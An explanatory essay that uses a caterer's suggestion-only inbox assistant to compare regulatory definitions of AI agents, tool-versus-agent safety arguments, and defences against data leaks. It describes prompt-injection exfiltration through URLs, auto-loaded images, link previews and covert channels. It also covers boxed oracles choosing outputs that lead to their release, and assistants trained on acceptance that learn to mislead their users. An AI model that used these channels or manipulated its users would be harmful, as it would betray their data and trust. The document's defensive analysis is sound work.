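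This test excludes most systems that only answer or advise, but whether it covers the inbox assistant depends on where the suggestions go. If they stay in the assistant's own queue, the assistant changes nothing outside itself and is out of scope, however many searches it runs. If it saves drafts in the caterer's Gmail account, it makes a persistent change in somebody else's system, so a literal reading of the test could include it. However, NIST does not seem to have been worried about changes like an unsent draft.

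An assistant with an approval step is more clearly in scope, because the software can send the email once the caterer agrees. NIST lists approvals for consequential actions among the possible controls on agent systems, which suggests that a system with an approval step can still be an agent.

The label had little practical effect in this case, because NIST (2026) said that the responses, due by 9 March 2026, would inform voluntary guidelines. NIST also did not call the excluded systems safe. It asked about risks including prompt injection, which can reach an assistant that reads email but can't change anything. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, report that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

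The label may matter more when a company chooses its security controls. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) lists one document on controls for generative AI and another for agentic AI. A company that classed its inbox assistant as generative might never consult the agentic AI document, even if the assistant searched years of mail.

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued joint advice, published as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It distinguishes generative AI, which commonly produces text and other content "intended for human use or action", from agentic AI, which can plan and take actions without requiring human intervention. By that distinction, the one-call assistant is generative AI, since it writes a reply for the caterer to use or ignore.

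The searching assistant is harder to classify. The agencies say that agentic systems pursue underspecified objectives, act autonomously, show goal-directed behaviour and make long-term plans, a list close to the four characteristics that Chan and colleagues used to grade agency. They also list "action and execution privileges" among an agent's key attributes, but their examples include permission to interact with tools, and a mailbox search is a tool. Elsewhere they write that a system's components let it perceive its environment and, "where applicable", take action. The assistant could therefore count as an agent because it runs searches, even though its final output is for a person to use. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* summarises the definition more narrowly, as systems that reason, plan, decide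 and act without human intervention.

The agencies recommend, in non-binding advice, using agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. An inbox that receives contracts and password-reset links is sensitive. If the searching assistant is an agent, the caterer should probably let it read much less of her mail or not use it at all, even if it can't send anything.

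Like NIST, the Five Eyes agencies treat human approval as a safeguard for agents. They want people to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and they want designers or operators, not the AI system, to decide when approval is necessary. By that standard, the caterer's assistant shouldn't be able to decide that a reply is too routine to need her approval.

Later US texts still emphasise action, though their vocabulary has changed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications. The new term doesn't mean that the systems are superhuman. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines SI agents as systems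 that can interact with an environment, receive information and autonomously execute actions towards a specified goal. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, so they aren't intended for the caterer.

The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits, policies or security measures. They exclude actions caused by prompt injection, because they treat the attacker's text as an instruction. Their examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised payments. If an assistant left an important email out of its summary in pursuit of a goal of its own, the omission would be hard to report under this definition, because the assistant might have taken no action beyond writing the summary the caterer asked for.

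NIST is also working on how to enforce limits on agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) describes principles, published on 27 October 2026, that separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. float4's proposal relies on the same protection. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them, with comments due by 18 December. Neither document treats an assistant as safe just because it is not classed as an agent.

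### Two rules written for advice

A European data protection case, SCHUFA (C-634/21), has already dealt with a company that only advised. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the information behind the score, it described its method only in general terms and argued that its customers made the decisions.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was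 too low.

The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might be unable to learn how her score was calculated, because the bank generally wouldn't know and SCHUFA wouldn't have to tell her. A test based on permissions would have treated SCHUFA as an adviser, since it couldn't grant or refuse a loan, but the court looked instead at what happened after SCHUFA gave its advice.

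Article 22 would not cover most of what the caterer's assistant proposes, since moving a tasting to Friday has no legal or similarly significant effect on anyone. But if the assistant ranked job applicants and she rejected almost everyone it ranked low without looking at their applications, the court's reasoning suggests that the ranking could count as the decision. This extends the judgment beyond its facts, because SCHUFA was a separate company selling scores to banks, while the caterer runs the assistant for her own business. Still, she would have difficulty using her final click to prove that a person had decided. If Article 22 applied, she would need one of its exceptions, such as the applicant's explicit consent, and would usually have to let the applicant obtain human review and contest the result.

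In the United States, some software that advises doctors escapes regulation as a medical device. Congress set the conditions in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains them in its guidance on clinical decision support software, most recently revised in January 2026. All four must hold:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or certain other signals and patterns, such as a heart trace.
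2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional isn't meant to rely primarily on them.

Suppose a patient writes to her doctor that a new tablet makes her dizzy, and an inbox assistant made for clinics suggests a lower dose. To meet the fourth condition, the assistant should give the doctor enough to check that advice, such as the relevant parts of the patient's record, the clinical guideline it used and a note of any important information that is missing. If it offers only the new dose, it will probably fail this condition, even though the doctor has to write the prescription. It would also fall outside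 this exemption if it sent the advice directly to the patient, because she isn't a health professional.

The conditions are harder to meet when time is short, because the FDA doesn't expect a professional to be able to review the basis of a recommendation properly in an emergency. The 2026 edition is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements.

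The fourth condition is awkward to apply to language models, because a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it arrived at its suggestion. The doctor can still check the suggestion against the guideline and the record, which may be enough to judge whether the dose is right, but she learns little from this about why the model suggested it.

### Permissions and reliance

These texts differ mainly in whether they classify the assistant by what it can do or by how much its output influences someone else. The table applies them to the assistant that can search but cannot send email. The last row assumes the clinic's version.

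| Text | What decides it | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Whether it takes actions | AI system; agent if a search is an action | None directly |
| EU AI Act | Whether it infers its outputs, then its use and influence | AI system; probably high-risk if made to rank job applicants | Duties for high-risk uses from December 2027 |
| NIST's request | Whether it can make persistent changes outside itself | Outside, if suggestions stay in its own queue | Not a subject of the inquiry |
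| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Whether it acts without needing a person | Unclear | If an agent, use only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
| SCHUFA | Whether someone draws strongly on its output | Possibly a decision, if the caterer follows its rankings | GDPR limits on automated decisions |
| FDA guidance | Whether a professional can review the basis of its advice | Exempt if she can and the other conditions hold | Otherwise, possible regulation as a medical device |

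Tests based on permissions are easier to apply. A developer can list the assistant's functions and account permissions before the caterer reads any suggestions, and an inspector can check the list. The result stays the same until someone changes the software or its settings. These tests are useful for judging whether an assistant could send or delete something by itself, but they don't detect changes in the caterer's habits. She might read every draft in the first week and approve them all unread by the tenth, with no change in the assistant's permissions.

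A test based on reliance, like the one in SCHUFA, would detect that change, but it is harder to use in advance. Two businesses could run identical software and get different verdicts, and the software's developer might not know which business had stopped checking. The acceptance rate alone wouldn't show this either. A caterer who accepts 95% of suggestions may be careless, or she may have read them all and found that most were good. An investigator would also need to know whether she opened the original emails and whether she caught the suggestions that were wrong.

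The FDA's fourth condition avoids part of this difficulty because it depends on whether the professional *can* check the advice, which a reviewer can assess before anyone uses the software. But a doctor with forty messages to answer may have every source in front of her and not look at any of them.

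## Whether advice is a way of acting: the formal arguments

The EU Court of Justice could treat SCHUFA's credit scores as decisions if lenders relied on them heavily enough, even though SCHUFA itself never refused anyone a loan. AI researchers had a similar dispute years earlier about whether a very capable system that only gives advice is safer than one that acts. Much of that dispute is about how the system chooses what advice to give, which a list of its permissions doesn't show.

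### Google Maps as a model for safe AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which worked on making advanced AI "friendly" to people. One of his complaints, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one and leaves the driver to follow or ignore it.

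Karnofsky described agents and tools as programs that first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data they have. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely results and other options that scored well. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, gives a hypothetical example in which an AI asked to "prevent human suffering" produces two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. A person shown both plans would reject the first, but an agent might carry it out before anyone saw it.

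The case for tools needs three premises, and the caterer's inbox assistant doesn't meet them equally well:

- A programmer can separate calculating the best action from executing it. This is easy for the inbox assistant, because the developer can leave out the function that sends email.
- The display tells the user enough to judge the advice. Google Maps draws the whole route, but a language model usually writes one draft with no ranked list of alternatives. The caterer could ask for three drafts with reasons, though the reasons may not reflect how the model arrived at them.
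- The score measures the action itself, not the effect of displaying it. Google Maps rates a route by the drive, however the route looks on the screen. If a developer trains an assistant to get its suggestions accepted, this premise fails, because acceptance *is* an effect of displaying the suggestion.

Karnofsky didn't state the premise about what the score measures. He saw no reason to expect trickery from a tool, since neither of its steps was an instruction to maximise anything. That seems right for Google Maps as he described it. But if the parameter in the calculation is the user's response, finding the best option means finding whatever works best on the user.

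He also considered the objection that a tool might do something dangerous to gather data. He answered that a tool would treat its data as fixed, or collect more only through a few simple actions that its developers had judged safe in advance. The one-call assistant treats its data as fixed, while the searching assistant meets the second condition if its searches can't leak anything.

### Yudkowsky's reply and the oracle in a box

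Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had already argued that an AI that only answers questions still needs goals "in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky found this argument vague and thought it didn't account for all the ordinary software that works as a tool.

Yudkowsky's 2012 reply was more specific, focusing on the step in which the program explains its plan. A programmer has to turn "Describe the consequences to the user", which sounds harmless in English, into something a computer can calculate, such as choosing the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to reality. The program would then be modelling the user and choosing its words for their effect on her.

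The caterer's assistant would have this problem under any of the obvious ways to score its suggestions. If the score measures how well her expectations match what happens, "this client will cancel" scores well when it discourages her from trying to keep him and he then cancels. If it measures how good the result is, a false statement scores well whenever it leads her to a profitable reply. If it measures how pleased she is, flattery scores well. Yudkowsky gave examples of this kind but didn't claim that any particular failure was certain.

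He also doubted that people could check the advice. A chess program might recommend a move based on a search through billions of positions, which no player can follow. The caterer can usually check advice more easily, since she can open the March quote and read the price, but a summary of two hundred old threads is harder to check. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in saying exactly what a person's approval of a suggestion adds to safety, a benefit float4 had taken for granted.

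Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a related design in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), an "oracle" AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They found considerable challenges in controlling even that. Karnofsky thought their oracle differed from his tool because the oracle was an agent trapped in a box, with a goal of its own, whereas a tool has no goal.

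*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents a simple model of the trapped agent. The oracle picks one output from a list, at least one output leads to its release, and release earns the highest possible reward, so any sufficiently intelligent system that maximises reward will pick an output that leads to release. The premises are deliberately pessimistic, because a design that is safe against an arbitrarily intelligent oracle should also be safe in easier cases.

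The caterer's arrangement doesn't reward drafts for freeing the assistant, so this model has little direct bearing on her case. But the same reasoning applies if the reward is for acceptance instead of release. Such a reward favours the drafts most likely to be accepted, whether or not they are the most useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke thought that very weak manipulative oracles already existed in 2017, and gave the example of news aggregators that deliver stories reinforcing what readers already believe.

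### Why a tool may not stay a tool

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues on economic and technical grounds that people will replace tools with agents even if tools are safer.

The economic reason is that people are slow. If human review takes half the time of a process, no improvement in the software can make the process more than twice as fast. Suppose the caterer needs five minutes to answer an email herself, but one minute to check a draft that the assistant writes in two seconds. The assistant saves her almost four minutes, but checking now takes about 97% of the remaining time. A faster model could save her at most two more seconds, so the only large saving left is to stop checking. Gwern expects users to check less anyway as they come to trust the system.

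The technical reason is that choosing what to look at, how long to think and when to stop helps a system both answer questions and act. The searching assistant, for example, gives a better answer about the March price because the model can choose which old messages to open. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by declining to act, assuming it has had enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

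OpenClaw's popularity fits the economic argument, and so does Anthropic's decision to let users switch off Claude's approval step in Gmail. However, Gwern is predicting what people will build and buy, and a suggestion-only assistant does not become more dangerous because competing assistants can act. The economic pressure also varies by user. A high-frequency trading firm loses money if it waits for a person to review each trade, but the caterer can spare a minute to review each email.

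### A causal test for agency

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Their definition of agency doesn't mention permissions.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

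0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with a probability of 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese to the left square nine times out of ten and gives the mouse time to learn this. A mouse that switches to choosing left is responding to what its choice brings about. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't adapt when the pipe gets wider, so it isn't an agent, however well it blocked the pipe before.

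A second experiment checks why the mouse switched. If the experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up, moving the cheese should no longer change its choice.

The plain webhook fails the first experiment. If the caterer stops looking at her task list, the script goes on adding "check your email".

A model that its developer trained once and then left unchanged generally fails too. Kenton and colleagues compare such systems with a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working the same way. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Similarly, they count a reinforcement-learning system (one that learns by trial and reward) together with its training as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy that training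 produces.

Language models complicate this, because a developer can use words to tell a fixed model about a change. Suppose the developer adds "the owner now rejects replies longer than fifty words" to the model's instructions, and the drafts get shorter. The model may be adapting to the consequences of its drafts, or it may have taken the sentence as an order to be brief. The second experiment could help distinguish these explanations. The developer could add that nobody will ever see the drafts. If they still get shorter, the model is probably just following an order.

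Suppose the vendor records which suggestions its customers accept and retrains the model every month to get more suggestions accepted. If customers begin to reject long replies, next month's model writes shorter ones. If the accept button instead registered clicks at random, regardless of the draft, retraining would not systematically favour any length. The model and its retraining process together pass both experiments, so by this definition they are an agent with acceptance as its goal, even though the assistant can't send an email.

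As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, the verdict depends on what the analyst examines. The caterer's assistant will look like a fixed model over an afternoon, but may look like an agent over six months of updates. The choice of variables also affects which goal the analyst finds. If the vendor ultimately wants subscription renewals and the analysis leaves them out, acceptance will look like the final goal when it's only a means to renewals.

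### Two drafts, one accurate and one easy to accept

The client from the earlier example asks whether the March price of £40 a head still holds. The quote was valid for sixty days, and the price has probably risen to £44. The model could write either of two drafts, with these invented probabilities:

| | Probability that it is correct | Probability that the caterer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft A: "The price is now £44" | 0.90 | 0.55 |
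| Draft B: "Yes, £40 still holds" | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Draft B is more pleasant to send and matches the figure she remembers. Training for accuracy selects draft A, by 0.90 to 0.10, while training for acceptance selects draft B, by 0.80 to 0.55. If drafts like B get more clicks, retraining makes them more common without anyone having to tell the model to mislead her.

A vendor might combine the two objectives, giving acceptance a weight of w and accuracy a weight of 1 − w. Draft B then wins when its advantage in acceptance outweighs its disadvantage in accuracy:

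0.25 × w > 0.80 × (1 − w)

This is true when w is above about 0.76, so giving accuracy a quarter of the weight is enough to select draft A. The result is less reassuring when the difference is subtler. If draft B only left out an awkward detail and had a 0.80 chance of being correct, it would win at any w above about 0.29.

In this example, Kenton and colleagues' test detects whether the draft that training selects depends on how the caterer reacts. Suppose she loses money on an old quote and starts checking prices before she accepts anything, so that draft B's chance of acceptance falls to 0.30. Training for acceptance now selects draft A instead of draft B, while training for accuracy selects draft A whether or not she checks prices.

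Vendors have a reason to train for acceptance, since every click gives them a label without extra work, while somebody has to look up the correct price. They might try to avoid the problem by training on acceptance predicted by a separate model of the user instead of on live clicks. Kenton and colleagues examine a similar proposal for recommender systems, meant to remove any incentive to change people's opinions. They find that it may not work if the predictor is built from past clicks, as is common. A change in how people respond to recommendations then changes the predictor, which in turn changes the recommendations.

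### If nobody trains on the clicks

The incentive argument is much weaker without a feedback loop from users' choices. A vendor could train a model once, sell it and never collect data on which drafts customers accept. No process would then favour drafts for their effect on the caterer. She would still face errors, such as a wrong price, and attacks, such as a stranger's email that gets the assistant to write what the stranger wants, but the assistant would not get steadily better at winning her approval.

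This objection applies to many possible products, and it shows that having effects through advice isn't enough to make a suggestion-only assistant an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense. Even with a loop, the most accurate draft will often be the one most likely to be accepted, since a caterer who keeps sending out wrong prices will probably notice. Accuracy and acceptance diverge most when a mistake is hard to spot or does its damage long after the user accepts the draft. How often people accept suggestions with such mistakes has to be measured by experiment.

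However, it can be hard to tell whether there is a loop. Developers commonly train chat models on people's ratings of their answers before release, and what pleased the raters may also please the caterer. A developer who tries two sets of instructions and keeps the one that gets more acceptances has manually created a loop. Software that shows the model a list of the drafts the caterer rejected also creates one. A buyer should ask whether the vendor "trains on customer data", and also whether acceptance records affect later suggestions by any other route, including the instructions and any saved profile.

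### Predictions that change what they predict

Advice can also change events when no incentive is involved, because acting on a prediction can help make it true. Suppose the assistant marks an enquiry as "unlikely to book". The caterer therefore leaves it until last, and the client hires someone else, partly because of the delay.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They measure a model's error by its performative risk:

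PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for a case and its outcome, ℓ for the size of the model's error on that case, and E for the average. Ordinary machine learning assumes the cases come from one fixed distribution. D(θ) is the distribution that results from using the model with settings θ, so changing the model also changes the cases on which its error is measured.

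Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their equations also apply to the inbox. Suppose half the caterer's enquiries come from returning clients and half from new ones. The assistant predicts that a returning client will book with a probability of 0.5 + θ, and that a new client will with a probability of 0.5 − θ. The caterer gives more attention to clients with higher predictions, so the true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ for returning clients and 0.3 − 0.2θ for new ones. There are three natural ways to choose θ, and the table shows what each means for new clients.

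| How the developer chooses θ | θ | Predicted to book | Actually book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the effect of the predictions | 0.20 | 30% | 26% |
| Retrain until the model stops changing | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| Minimise performative risk | 0.33 | 17% | 23% |

Retraining takes θ from 0.20 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and so on towards 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues call such an end point performatively stable, and prove that retraining reaches one if the error measure is well behaved and the distribution doesn't shift too much when the model changes. At that point, an auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong, since the assistant predicts that 25% of new clients will book and 25% do. But if the assistant had given every client the same score, 30% of the new clients would have booked.

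Minimising performative risk makes the predictions for new clients almost seven percentage points too low, yet the average squared error falls slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183. More extreme predictions push booking rates further from 50%, where outcomes are easier to predict. A training process that accounts for its own influence can therefore reduce its error by making clients more predictable, here to the disadvantage of the new ones. According to Gwern, Bostrom had a similar concern about oracles. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is also performative because, as Gwern points out, so many drivers follow its routes that it changes the traffic it reports on.

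A prediction can still have a desirable influence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to influence an outcome, and gives the example of predicting a medical condition in time to prevent it. Similarly, if the assistant warns that a client is about to cancel and the caterer saves the booking with a phone call, the warning was useful because it helped prevent the cancellation it predicted. Training the assistant on the outcome would count that warning as a mistake.

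### Scoring the advice that nobody sees

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main remedy is a "counterfactual oracle", which can earn a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, and at random, the software hides the oracle's answer, waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer against the outcome. The rest of the time people see the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. The reward is

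R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the software hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when the oracle reports its honest expectation. One such score is −(F − o)², the negative of the squared error. Since only hidden answers count, the oracle can't gain anything by influencing its readers, and the best answer is its expectation of F in a world where nobody sees the answer.

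They tested the design on predictions of the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. During training, the oracle's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it was predicting what profits would have been if no prediction had been published.

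The design avoids rewarding the oracle for accuracy on *published* predictions. With that reward, the same formula would make 10.5 the best answer for that company, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The answer would be perfectly accurate, but publishing it would have caused 4.5 of the 10.5.

An inbox assistant could use this method with little disruption. It might hide its predictions for one message in fifty, let the caterer handle those messages unaided, and train only on them. If she gets fifty messages a day, that gives one training case a day, which is slow for a single business but not for a vendor with thousands of customers. The resulting warnings would describe what is likely to happen if she isn't warned, which is what she needs to know to prevent a cancellation. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about asking an oracle for future risks.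 It also describes a variant that hides answers only inside the system's own planning model, so the user never misses a real one.

The method is less suited to choosing a reply. When the software hides a draft, the caterer doesn't send it, so nobody learns how the client would have reacted. Armstrong and O'Rourke face the same difficulty when the question is whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn to answer it only if someone tests the treatment while the oracle's answer is hidden. The caterer must also avoid asking a second assistant the same question about a hidden case, or the first will learn to predict a world that includes the second one's advice.

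Their other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", can only give answers from a list that people consider safe. For the inbox, the list might be "accept the new date", "decline" and "ask for more time". This leaves little room for manipulative wording, but it also removes most of the benefit of having a machine write the draft. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the reward must depend on one answer at a time. Otherwise, answers that are safe individually could add up to something dangerous, much as the caterer could approve every suggestion in a harmful pattern. Because people do see these answers, a prediction from the list can still be self-fulfilling.

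### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more ambitious remedy, a "non-agentic" system called Scientist AI. It is meant to explain observations, not to act on the world or please people. One part generates theories that could account for the data, another uses them to answer questions, and both track their uncertainty. The researchers also suggest using the system as a guardrail that would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block it if the risk is too high.

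If asked about the March price, such a system would report a 10% probability that £40 still holds and explain that the quote has probably expired. Her approval would play no part in its training, which removes the incentive that favoured draft B. Its predictions could still be performative, because the caterer may neglect a client after reading an honest estimate as easily as after reading a biased one. Gwern's technical argument also challenges the proposal, because a system that can't choose what to investigate may learn less than one that can, and its developers will be tempted to let it choose.

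The software around such a system could also supply the goal that its training left out. A developer could have the system estimate the probability that the caterer will accept each of ten drafts, then queue the draft with the highest estimate. She would still get draft B, even if every estimate were honest.

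## What removing write access does and does not guarantee

Changing an assistant's training affects what it suggests, while removing its power to act limits the damage an attacker can do once the model follows instructions hidden in an email.

Removing write access affects confidentiality, which concerns who can learn the data, differently from integrity, which concerns who can change it. For example, Google offers a permission that only lets a program send email. A program with that permission threatens the integrity of the caterer's correspondence, because it can write to clients in her name, but it can't leak the contents of her mailbox because it can't read them. An assistant with read-only access threatens confidentiality instead, because it can read her mailbox but can't change it or send email.

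Removing write access protects integrity directly. If the software has no function for deleting mail and the account permission doesn't allow deletion, a stranger's email can't make the assistant delete a message. Confidentiality is harder to protect because the assistant already has the data when the attack begins, so the developer has to close every route by which the data could leave.

### Lampson's confinement problem

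Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes this difficulty. A customer gives data to a service that somebody else wrote, and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the service's owner. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data. Bad work leaves evidence in the output, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Similarly, the caterer may eventually notice a wrong price in a draft, but her suggestion queue could look normal even after her contracts had leaked.

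Lampson listed ways the service could leak data. It could write the data to a file for its owner to collect, or send it to another of the owner's programs. It could also encode data in the bill, which Lampson called a legitimate channel because the owner has to receive a copy. A strict format for bills would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" but wouldn't eliminate it. Finally, it could use covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For example, the service could vary how heavily it uses a shared computer, and another program could measure the changes in speed.

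One of his examples needs only permission to read. Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. On such a system, the service can send one bit by either opening or not opening a file that the service's owner can write to. The owner reads the bit by trying to open the file for writing, which fails if the service has it open. With three such files, two of them used to keep the programs in step, the service can send a stream of bits without changing any file's contents.

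Lampson's simplest remedy, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He considered this "quite impractical" and proposed a weaker rule that lets it call only programs that are trustworthy or also confined. Applying this rule reveals problems that wouldn't appear in a list of the inbox assistant's own functions. Many calendar programs email the guests when someone moves an event, so an assistant that can edit the caterer's calendar can contact her clients. If her accountant's software collects every message labelled "invoice", an assistant that can only add labels can send her mail to the accountant.

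According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but closing the covert channels would slow a system down unreasonably. An attacker who targets an inbox assistant will seldom need a covert channel, because an ordinary web address can carry the data.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

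Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns users not to combine three capabilities:

- Access to private data. The caterer's assistant has this because it reads her mail.
- Exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model. The assistant has this too, because anyone can email her.
- The ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

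Removing the function that sends email doesn't necessarily remove the third capability. Willison counts any web request as that capability, even one that only loads an image, and he includes giving the user a link to click.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

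- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

A session lasts as long as the model keeps the same text in its context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta calls for human approval of the agent's actions or some other reliable check.

In Meta's main example, an "Email-Bot" receives spam with instructions to forward the inbox's private contents to the attacker. The developer can stop this attack by removing any one of the properties, but the choice matters to the caterer. Without [A], the bot would read only mail from trusted senders, so it couldn't help with new clients. An attacker might also control a trusted client's account. Without [B], the bot could write a polite acknowledgement but couldn't find the March quote. To remove [C], Meta would let the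 bot send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. This is essentially what float4 proposed on Hacker News.

Meta's property [C] is broader than Willison's third capability because it includes changing state. An assistant that could delete mail but not contact anyone would avoid the lethal trifecta and still break Meta's rule. Willison is concerned with data theft, whereas Meta also wants to prevent unauthorized changes.

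A suggestion-only assistant blocks the last step of the attack if sending email was the only way to get data out. Meta evidently doesn't assume that it is. It describes a travel assistant that reads the web and has a customer's private details. To keep the assistant within the rule, Meta requires confirmation of every action and also prevents the assistant from visiting web addresses it has constructed itself.

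The order of steps can also help. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet and then access internal systems, if the software permanently cuts off its outside communication at that point. An inbox assistant could look up a venue's parking rules before opening the mailbox. Looking them up afterward is dangerous because the search terms could then contain something from her mail.

### Which features open a way out

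The table takes the features that a developer might give an inbox assistant and assumes that it can't send email.

| Feature | Does it open an outward channel? | What an attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching the mailbox | No | Another feature to carry the data out |
| Searching the web | Yes | A way to see the search terms or the visits that follow |
| Opening links | Yes | A server that records the addresses visitors request |
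| Loading images in a suggestion | Yes, without a click | The same kind of server |
| Showing clickable links | Yes, if the caterer clicks | A link that looks worth opening |
| Saving drafts in the mailbox | Only when someone sends the draft, or if opening it loads an image | A recipient or image that she overlooks |

Most of these channels send data out inside a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link tells the website exactly which address was requested, and that websites commonly log these requests. An attacker can therefore send an email instructing the model to add a private detail to the end of an address on the attacker's server and request that address. The attacker can then read the detail in the server's log, even if the page is blank.

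Images make the attack easier because the user doesn't have to do anything. Microsoft (2025) describes an attack in which the model's output contains an image whose address includes the stolen data, which the user's browser sends out when it loads the image. A link works only if the user clicks it, but she can't always tell by looking whether it is safe. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* demonstrated a link that carried sign-in codes in invisible characters.

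Where the caterer reads her suggestions also matters. Willison (2024) noted that Slack and Discord fetch any link that appears in a chat to show a title and a picture. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that such a preview makes the same kind of request as a click. OpenClaw had this weakness by default when people used it through Telegram, though one line in its settings turned the previews off. If a developer moved the caterer's queue from a plain text file to a chat app, the assistant could gain a way to send data out without any change to its permissions.

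Web searches are a less direct way to leak data, since the search terms go to a search company and not to the attacker. The terms may still reveal something, particularly if the search tool passes them on to other sites. In Deep Research, its feature for long investigations, OpenAI checks searches as well as page visits for data leaks.

### How much a link can carry

An attacker needs very little room. Suppose the end of a link is 100 characters long, and each character is one of 64 symbols (the capital and small letters, the digits and two punctuation marks). Each character carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so the link carries

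100 × 6 = 600 bits.

A six-digit login code has 10⁶ possible values, which takes

log₂ 10⁶ ≈ 19.9 bits,

or 20 in whole bits. One link could therefore hold 30 login codes, or about 75 characters of ordinary text at 8 bits each. A single code fits into four characters, so limiting the length of links would achieve almost nothing. It would also fit into the "tens of bits" that Lampson thought a strictly formatted bill might leak.

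Lampson suggested that a customer who could accept some leakage might limit a channel's capacity instead of closing it. The caterer's queue, for example, might show only links to eight fixed pages. An attacker who could see which one she opened would learn 3 bits from each click and need seven clicks to learn a login code, which would probably have expired by then. A slow channel is still dangerous for secrets that last and for very small ones, such as whether the caterer is bidding for a particular contract, which takes only one bit to reveal.

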